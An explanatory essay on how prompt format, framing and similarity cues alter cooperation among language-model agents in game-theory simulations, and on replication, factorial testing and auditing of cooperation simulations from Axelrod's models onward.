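In May 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the format of a persona, a short description of an agent's character and aims, can change how much language models cooperate. They gave two copies of the same model the same persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a two-column table, and ran each condition 30 times. Replacing the paragraph with the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

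The October follow-up by Ye and colleagues has slightly different figures and covers every pair of formats. The table shows the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points:

| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | List to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

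All four models cooperated most when the game was described in a paragraph, although GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table. GPT-5.2 and Claude cooperated distinctly less with the list than with the other two formats, while Gemini cooperated distinctly more with the paragraph than with the other two. Format also affected DeepSeek. Its 1-point difference excludes the table, which lowered its cooperation by nearly 8 points.

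### Whether the three personas mean the same

These numbers measure the effect of format only if the three versions are otherwise equivalent. Ye and colleagues print the texts in an appendix, and they differ in more than layout:

| Paragraph | List and table | Label in the table |
|---|---|---|
| "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
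| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

Competitiveness is a condition attached to another instruction in the paragraph, but a separate instruction in the list, next to the one about long-term payoff. A model that takes "competitive" to mean scoring more than the opponent has a reason to defect, because no player can outscore its opponent in this game by cooperating.

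Gemini's results fit this explanation. The list and the table share the same four phrases, and both lowered Gemini's cooperation by 36 points. But GPT-5.2 cooperated on 97% of moves with the table and 23% with the list, so the phrases cannot be the whole cause. The table's labels might explain the difference. They mark only the long-term payoff as the goal and present competitiveness as a matter of style, whereas the list gives all four lines equal weight. If so, GPT-5.2 was responding to a difference in meaning that the researchers had not intended. Breaking the original paragraph into bullets without changing a word would show how much of the effect comes from layout alone.

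The same appendix contains two versions of the paragraph. One applies "long term" to the payoff, and the other applies it to staying competitive. This slip may well affect how these models respond, though it would be trivial in most research.

### Moral language, risk and the record of play

Ye and colleagues then kept the paragraph persona and changed the description of the game. The neutral version names the Prisoner's Dilemma and calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moral version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. The risk version presents cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

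In a further test they changed how the program displays earlier rounds, using either a table or sentences, with or without summary statistics. The results from Ye and colleagues are again in percentage points, and the last column gives the largest difference between any two displays:

| Model | Neutral to moral | Neutral to risk | Display of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 | 6.2 |
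| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 | 1.0 |

Moral language clearly raised cooperation only in GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's two changes and Claude's 3-point rise were statistically significant but small, and none of Gemini's changes were significant. The display of history matters little for three of the models. The evidence for Gemini is too imprecise to tell, since a true difference of 14 points would not be small.

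The framings also differ in more than tone. Only the neutral version names the game, so part of the effect could come from models failing to recognise a famous dilemma in the other versions. The risk version also misdescribes the payoffs. Defecting always earns at least 1 point and cooperating can earn 0, so defection is the safer move.

Two set-ups that both count as neutral produced cooperation rates at least 17 points apart in GPT-5.2. Moral wording raised the model's cooperation by 19 points in the framing experiment, so its rate with neutral wording was at most 81%. In the persona experiment, it cooperated on 98% of moves when given the paragraph persona and a plain description of the game. This gap is almost as large as the effect of the moral framing. The printed prompts differ in several ways; for instance, the neutral framing includes the goal of maximising total points over all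 rounds, while the other prompt asks for a "reasonable action". Whatever caused the gap, it makes a single neutral baseline an unreliable reference point for measuring the effect of a framing.

### A copy or a fixed program

Ye and colleagues also matched each model with four simple programs: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. The results against constant cooperation are easy to interpret, because each round earns the model 3 points if it cooperates and 5 if it defects. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the paragraph. This is the largest gap possible, so it must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and in practically none with the table. The same calculation gives the figure for the list:

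| GPT-5.2's persona | Cooperation with a constant cooperator | Cooperation with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | About 100% | 98% |
| List | About 73% | 23% |
| Table | About 0% | 97% |

The ranking of the list and the table reverses when the opponent changes. A researcher who tested personas only against simple programs would conclude that the table leads to the most exploitation, while one who tested only pairs of copies would conclude that it leads to almost as much cooperation as the paragraph.

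In October, Ye and colleagues compared the average size of a format's effect when models played the four programs with its size when they played copies of themselves. Switching from a paragraph to a list had a larger effect between copies in GPT-5.2 (75 points, against 27 with the programs), Claude (78 against 32) and Gemini (36 against 7), but a smaller one in DeepSeek (1 against 10). Switching from a paragraph to a table had a smaller effect between copies in both GPT-5.2 (1 against 59) and Claude (14 against 43). Play between two language models can therefore reduce a format's effect as well as increase it.

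Ye and colleagues attribute these changes to interaction between the agents, but interaction cannot explain all of them. With the table persona, GPT-5.2 defected against the constant cooperator from the first round, when neither player had a history to react to. Against a copy of itself, it must usually have cooperated in the first round, because its overall cooperation rate reached 97%. This first-round difference comes from the prompt, which describes the constant cooperator as a fixed policy unknown to the agent and the copy as another model with the same prompt framing. An agent that expects its opponent to reason as it does has a motive to cooperate that it lacks against a fixed policy. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of interaction with the effect of one sentence about the opponent. Giving all agents the same sentence would separate the two effects.

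### Telling an agent that its opponent is similar

Sentences of this kind can be powerful. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 2 points each, mutual defection 1, exploiting 3 and being exploited 0. Without any information about the opponent, every model except the old GPT-4o defected practically every time. (Claude Haiku 4.5 was among them, although it cooperated on at least 77% of moves in the ten-round game with the paragraph persona.)

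The researchers then told each model that its opponent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher levels.

Claude's strange result, defecting against nearly identical opponents, depended on the wording. When the prompt also named a test from which the similarity score supposedly came, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with the score and stayed high once the score reached about 60%. The quality of the evidence behind the score mattered much less. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely disregarded scores based on random coin tosses or die rolls, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time,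 respectively, when such a score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score only to say it was unavailable.

Describing the relationship as a difference instead of a similarity significantly lowered cooperation in some models. The researchers had discarded their first wording, which only told the model how similar it was to its opponent, as a percentage. Some models interpreted this as a correlation between answers, others as the chance that both players draw from the same distribution, and others as a vague likeness in style or values, so averaging their choices would have combined answers to three different questions.

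### Larger payoffs

Kundu and colleagues propose a simple formula for when similarity should lead to cooperation. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as the agent with probability $b$ and otherwise defects. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for being exploited. Cooperating then earns $bR+(1-b)S$ on average and defecting earns $P$, so cooperation is better when

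$$b>\frac{P-S}{R-S}$$

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 50%. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves it unchanged. Giving each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates raises $R$ from 2 to 5 and lowers the threshold to 20%. Giving 7 extra points instead lowers it to about 11%. The game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma in every case, because defecting still earns more than cooperating whatever the opponent does.

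The models mostly followed this pattern. Multiplying the payoffs had no qualitative effect. With the extra points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation once similarity reached 10–30%. Claude also cooperated at lower similarity scores than before but still stopped at very high ones, and GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting. Most of the models therefore responded differently to changes that affect the incentives and changes that only make the numbers bigger. But with ten answers per setting, a cooperation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, so this test could miss moderate effects of scaling.

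Most of the experiments used low reasoning effort. Higher effort brought the choices closer to the formula, with more cooperation above the threshold and less below it. This is consistent with the models' written reasoning, which is nearly always about the agent's own payoff and seldom about the welfare of both players.

The formula works less well for groups. It gives the same 50% threshold for a three-player public goods game, yet similarity produced much less cooperation there. The study also gives agents no history of play, so an agent never learns whether a supposedly similar opponent behaves like it.

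### Groups of models and groups of people

If wording can change cooperation this much, a match between language models and people might be a coincidence that depends on one prompt. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, with published results from human experiments. The standard version of each repeated game ran 30 times for all but one model.

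In human studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, average cooperation ranges from 20% to 50%. Ten of the twelve models cooperated more than this, on at least 73% of moves, and the other two cooperated less, on at most 7%.

In the public goods game, four players receive 20 points per round for ten rounds, and each gets back 0.4 points for every point that anyone contributes. People typically start by contributing about half and end near 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough data started within 10 percentage points of the human average, but no model ended there. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change and only one declined. Some examples, as shares of the 20 points:

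| Players | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 50% | About 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Simple conditional cooperator | 48% | 7% |

The last row shows a classical program that bases its contribution on what the others give. It reproduces the human decline better than any of the language models. The good match in the first round is also weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than it looks, because half of 20 is an obvious number to pick. Qwen3-14B contributed half on average in every run, from the first round to the last, so it matched the human starting average but not the decline that followed.

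Llama 4 agents matched the early decline in human cooperation on networks, but researchers had picked the model for its resemblance to people. Judging by Bin Tareaf's results, a model picked for other reasons would probably not have matched the decline.

The models also respond differently to punishment. In a well-known human experiment, contributions rose when players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Bin Tareaf could make the comparison for nine models, and in four of them the same option significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same.

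Part of this contrast comes from how much people and models contribute without punishment. People contribute little by the last round, so punishment can raise their contributions substantially. Several models already contribute nearly everything, and punishment could not have noticeably raised Gemma 2's contributions from 99%. This explains why contributions did not rise, but not a fall of 53 points. The agents may be punishing players who contribute, or contributing less after being punished, and it is impossible to distinguish these explanations from the averages alone.

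### Changes of form and changes of content

Bin Tareaf also tested how often changes to the set-up altered behaviour. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes that went further, such as giving the agent a different character, using moral language or altering the group size, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

This suggests that format matters less often than the experiments of Ye and colleagues imply. But the two sets of results are compatible, because an effect can be both rare and very large. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. The count of eight probably leaves out some moderate effects, because most altered versions ran only ten times and the statistical correction for testing so many versions was strict.

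Changing the content of a prompt could have even larger effects. A self-interested persona reduced cooperation from 100% to zero in both Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, but GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98% of moves when given a paragraph about maximising payoff and exploiting patterns. The effect of even a plainly selfish instruction therefore can't be predicted without testing it on the model in question.

An instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, nearly eliminating it. Researchers often add this instruction to improve answers, without considering it part of the game.

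### Stronger models

Most of the models in these studies are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Bin Tareaf used only models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and Kundu and colleagues mostly chose inexpensive ones. The reported effect sizes may well be out of date.

Some evidence suggests that better reasoning makes models attend more to the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other player refuses, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder got 40 points for refusing, which made it sensible to refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so reliably, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model, but it agrees with Kundu and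 colleagues, who found that more reasoning effort brings choices closer to their formula.

Stronger models may still be sensitive to wording. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the start of 2026, reacted far more strongly to the change from paragraph to list than Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2. A more capable model may detect differences in emphasis that a weaker one misses, such as whether competitiveness is presented as a goal or a style. Repeating the persona experiment with the newest models would take only 30 ten-round games per format. Adding a version that changes only the layout would show whether the models react to the form of the text or to its meaning.

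## Testing whether a result survives other designs

Small details could decide the result of a cooperation simulation long before agents were built on language models. In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod published a model in which agents cooperate with strangers who resemble them. Two other researchers rebuilt it and found that cooperation disappeared if one comparison in the program used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

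### Cooperation through tags

Each of the model's 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. In every generation, each agent meets a few others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Each act of help lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. The program then compares each agent with another one drawn at random, and the one with the higher score gets an offspring. Offspring inherit both numbers, each with a 10% chance of mutation.

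In Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's simulation, agents helped 73.6% of the time when they had three meetings per generation. The researchers concluded that cooperation can arise without reciprocity when agents help others whose tags are sufficiently similar to their own.

Roberts and Sherratt objected that agents in this model cannot refuse to help others with identical tags, because tolerance cannot fall below zero. They argued that if agents could refuse, a shared tag would no longer reliably predict behaviour. In their reply, *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002) conceded that their agents always donate to others with the same tag.

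Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, wrote two separate programs from the published description and ran each setting 30 times for 30,000 generations. Both programs closely matched the original results at three or more meetings per generation. At two meetings, both gave a donation rate of 42.6%, but the original paper reported 4.3%. A bug was unlikely, since both programs would have had to contain it. The published description omitted the rule for which agent reproduces when two scores are equal. Settling ties at random gave 42.6%, while letting the agent whose turn it was win every tie gave 4.4%.

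The tie rule hardly mattered at three or more meetings. But when Edmonds and Hales changed how tags were compared, requiring the difference between them to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, donations fell to 0.0% at every setting they tried. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance has to help its exact copies. With the strict rule, such an agent helps nobody but still receives help from more tolerant agents with the same tag, so free riders can take over any group of cooperators.

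Edmonds and Hales also recorded who helped whom, and found that agents almost never helped anyone whose tag differed from their own. When they added a very small amount of noise to inherited tags, so that offspring's tags were close to their parents' but not identical, the donation rate at three meetings fell from 73.7% to 1.5%. If similar tags were enough for cooperation, such a small change should have made little difference. They therefore narrowed the conclusion to say that cooperation can arise in this model if agents must help those with identical tags and groups of identical agents can copy themselves exactly.

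Wilensky and Rand (2007) report in *Making Models Match* that most agent-based models, apart from a few classics, had never been replicated by anyone but their original developer. When Radax and Rengs rebuilt Joshua Epstein's 1998 Prisoner's Dilemma model, they got qualitatively similar results, but statistical tests showed only a partial numerical match. They suspected that the original contained unstated assumptions.

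### Axelrod's norms over a million generations

Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms has 20 agents, each with a boldness, which sets how readily it defects, and a vengefulness, which is its probability of punishing a defector it sees. An agent that defects gains 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. When an agent punishes a defector, the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. In one version, agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it, with the same point losses, which Axelrod called a metanorm. He ran that version five times for 100 generations each, and every run ended with low boldness and high vengefulness. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

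Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran Axelrod's metanorms model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once the norm is in place, agents rarely defect, and then only when others are unlikely to see them. Agents who fail to punish these defections are seldom caught, so vengefulness has almost no effect on payoffs and drifts at random. When it drifts low enough, bold agents do well and the norm collapses.

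Galán and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed much sooner when they lowered the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%, or divided both payoff losses from the metanorm by ten. It also collapsed quickly when they replaced Axelrod's selection rule with a tournament between random pairs. But raising the reward for defection from 3 to 10 kept the norm in place in almost all runs. More frequent defections gave agents more opportunities to punish those who failed to punish defectors.

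Galán and Izquierdo found that last result, which few people would have thought to look for, with a simplified mathematical version of the model and then confirmed it by simulation. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (Traulsen and Schuster, 2003) similarly simplifies the tag model to study why its number of tolerant agents keeps fluctuating. A simplified model can suggest where to look, but it may leave out a detail that affects the result.

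Axelrod's description of the norms model was also ambiguous about what happens when every agent earns the same payoff, which is common when nobody defects. Galán and Izquierdo had to choose a rule, and they warn that a different one can significantly change the long-run results.

### Changing one choice or several

Rebuilding a model from its description can reveal choices that nobody wrote down. Researchers can test the choices they already know about more easily, by varying the settings of the existing program. The simplest method is to change one choice at a time and keep everything else fixed. If the result changes, the cause is clear. But the same change might have a different effect if the other choices were set differently, which this method doesn't test.

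A factorial design tests every combination instead. Timing and noise are a natural pair to combine, because asynchronous updating can destroy cooperation on a grid with noiseless copying but often helps when copying is noisy. In the following example, all the cooperation rates are invented:

| Invented cooperation rates | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous updating | 70% | 66% |
| Asynchronous updating | 68% | 24% |

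Suppose a researcher starts with synchronous updating and no noise. Changing only the timing lowers cooperation by 2 points, and adding only noise lowers it by 4. Both changes look harmless, and if their effects simply added up, making both would leave 64% cooperation. The actual figure is 24%, so defection wins. The interaction is the effect of timing with noise minus its effect without noise:

$$(24-66)-(68-70)=-40$$

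Reporting only the average effect of timing would also be misleading. Timing lowers cooperation by either 2 points or 42, so the average of 22 points is far from both.

Interactions are harder to measure precisely than single effects because they combine four averages instead of two. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, 30 runs per condition give a standard error of about 5 points for a single effect and about 7 for an interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the single effect would take 60 runs per condition.

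The experiments by Edmonds and Hales contain a real case that is even more extreme. In one test they fixed every agent's tolerance at zero, so that agents could help only those with identical tags. At three meetings per generation, the donation rates were:

| | Ties settled at random | Current agent wins ties |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance can evolve | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero | 75.3% | 0.0% |

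Starting from the top left, either change alone has almost no effect, but together they eliminate cooperation (an interaction of −75.3 points). The likely reason is that agents with zero tolerance and different tags cannot help each other, so they all score zero. If ties are settled at random, some agents still get two offspring, and these identical offspring can start helping each other. If the current agent wins every tie, each agent just replaces itself and no identical pair appears.

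Factorial tests are still rare for LLM agents. Ye and colleagues used one to test how past rounds are displayed, showing them as a table or in sentences, each with and without summary statistics. With GPT-5.2, adding the statistics lowered cooperation by 1.3 points when the history was a table and raised it by 1.8 points when it was in sentences, an interaction of only about 3 points. They tested the wording of the game only with the paragraph persona, so we don't know whether moral language would have the same effect on an agent whose persona is a list.

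The effect of timing may also depend on the number of agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, warn that a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may fail in a large population, where agents could learn to pre-empt each other by flooding the communication channels. They want researchers to isolate causes by building simulated societies with adjustable settings.

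Multiverse analysis takes the factorial idea further. Social scientists use it to check whether a finding depends on how they processed their data. They run every reasonable version of the analysis and report the full range of results. The same method works for simulation design, but the number of designs grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 designs. Running each design 30 times would take about 614,000 queries for a ten-round game between two LLM agents.

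Running a random sample of designs takes less computation than running all of them. A sample of 100 could estimate the share of designs in which a conclusion holds, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, but could still miss a reversal that requires a rare combination of settings. The share also depends on which designs are on the list. Adding many near-copies of a design in which the conclusion holds would make the conclusion look more robust without providing much new evidence.

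### Auditing a claim about cooperation

Ye and colleagues propose a scheme for auditing LLM simulations. It lists eight kinds of design-level choice, such as the model, the agents' memory, the interaction rules and the network. It also lists five kinds of representation-level choice, such as text format and wording. Turn order appears on both lists, but in a cooperation game it usually belongs with the design-level choices, because a player who moves second may know what the first player did.

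In an audit, researchers first state the claim and what would count as preserving it. They decide which choices are relevant to the claim and which belong only to the implementation. Before looking at any results, they also fix the alternatives to test, the number of runs and the amount of change they will tolerate. They then report the size and uncertainty of each effect and reach one of four verdicts:

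| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds in all the variations tested, with enough coverage and precision |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise |

Ye and colleagues consider the claim that two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They judge it implementation-sensitive because the format of the persona, which they consider irrelevant, changed the cooperation rate by 75 points. The framing of the game also affected cooperation, but they consider framing relevant, so the claim should specify which framing it covers. The display of past rounds, another choice they consider irrelevant, had a smaller effect. Whether the claim survives that effect depends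 on how much change is tolerated, and they did not set a limit.

If the claim were about deployed AI agents, the same drop would make it scope-limited instead, because prompt format is a relevant condition for those agents.

Suppose the claim is that DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation rate changes by no more than 10 points. The largest differences Ye and colleagues found for this model were 7.7 points for persona format, 8.8 for framing and 1.0 for the display of history. All three are within the tolerance, but the true difference behind an estimate of 8.8 may well be above 10, so the verdict should be inconclusive unless the confidence intervals also stay below 10. With a tolerance of 5 points, the claim would fail on persona format.

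A missing criterion has already affected one verdict. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues judged the claim that their social-media simulation produces echo chambers to be scope-limited, because most interactions were between agents with similar opinions for only some starting networks. In October, they called the claim inconclusive, reasoning that changes in the strength of the pattern did not show whether it had crossed a specified threshold.

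### Whether audits ask too much

One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to its details. Simulations without language models depend on their starting conditions, and experiments with people depend on who takes part. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for this. Machine-learning researchers test models on data that was not used to train them, and social scientists use methods such as multiverse analysis. LLM simulations need their own checks because text can vary in many ways, and it is hard to predict which will matter. The history of the tag model supports this reply. The model's sensitivity was no reason to dismiss it, and testing it led to a narrower claim with better support.

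Another objection is that testing many designs takes too many resources. Ye and colleagues answer that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. Someone who uses a simulation to generate hypotheses only needs to show that the result is not an accident of one prompt, model or random seed. A claim about why agents cooperate needs more tests, and a claim meant to guide policy needs the most. Researchers who cannot test everything should focus on the choices closest to the proposed mechanism, try a meaningful range of alternatives, and report what they left untested.

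Some simulations need far more queries than others. Thirty runs of the two-agent game take 600 queries per condition, not counting retries. In the social-media simulation, each of 100 agents has a 30% chance of being active in each of 15 rounds, so 30 runs take about 13,500 queries. A small laboratory could test dozens of variations of the game with the queries needed for two conditions of the social-media simulation.

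Researchers may not be able to identify the important choices in advance. Ye and colleagues write that nobody can tell which choices matter without testing them, and few people would have ranked the strict comparison of tags among the most important. One solution is to screen many choices with a few runs each, then study in more detail the ones that affect the results. Five runs per condition would easily reveal an effect as large as that of the strict comparison but would miss many smaller ones. Screening choices one at a time would also miss interactions like the one between tolerance and ties.

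Ye and colleagues also consider the more basic objection that LLM simulations should only generate hypotheses about people, because language models are not human. They reply that researchers already use such simulations to evaluate policies, so standards are needed. They accept that even a robust result is weaker evidence about people than an experiment with human participants. The objection is much weaker for claims about AI agents, because the simulation then contains the kind of system under study.

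### What counts as an observation

An independent run has its own random events and is unaffected by other runs. Ye and colleagues treat each run as one observation. The 600 choices in thirty ten-round games between two agents are not 600 observations, because an early defection can cause many later ones.

Ye and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by 75.2 points between the paragraph and the list, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.0 to 88.3, or about 13 points either way. If all 600 choices in each condition had been independent, the margin would have been about 3.5 points. The 600 choices therefore gave about as much information as 40 independent ones.

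The 512 assistants in the simulation by Willis and colleagues copy one another, so the final share of Collective assistants in one run is one observation, not 512. Adding assistants reduces the effect of chance on each run but does not show how much the outcome varies between runs.

A long run can sometimes replace many short ones. In Axelrod's norms model, mutation can turn any population into any other, so Galán and Izquierdo could show that the starting conditions eventually stop mattering. A single run, if long enough, would therefore spend the right proportion of its time with and without the norm. But if the population goes many thousands of generations without gaining or losing the norm, even a very long run may contain only a few such changes, and the precision of the estimated proportion depends on how many there are.

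The number of runs limits what researchers can rule out. If an outcome never occurs in five runs, its true probability could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 runs the upper limit is about 10%, and with 1,000 runs it is 0.3%. So although the norm succeeded in all five of Axelrod's runs, it could still fail within 100 generations in a large minority of runs. He would have needed longer runs to discover the later collapse, because even 1,000 runs of 100 generations would have ended too early to show it.

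More runs also make very small differences detectable. Switching DeepSeek V3.2's persona from a paragraph to a list lowered cooperation by only 1.3 points, but the drop was statistically significant. This shows that format has some effect, but researchers need a tolerance set in advance to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

Results can change between studies even with 30 runs per condition. In May, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly strengthened their tendency to interact with like-minded agents, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In October, using the same model and number of runs, they found that only the activity change had a significant effect. The stricter statistical tests they used in October cannot explain why the estimated effect of the extra posts on their main measure shrank from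 0.030 to 0.001. The drop may be due to chance or to some other change between the studies.

Repeated runs can also share something that never varies, such as a prompt or a set of strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs per condition, for example, show precisely how one set of strategies competes but not how a newly written set would do. Likewise, 30 runs with one prompt provide information about that prompt. Researchers need to sample prompts to support a claim about prompts in general, and models to support a claim about LLM agents in general. The four models that Ye and colleagues tested reacted very differently to the same change of format, so thousands more runs would measure each of them more exactly but reveal little about a fifth model.
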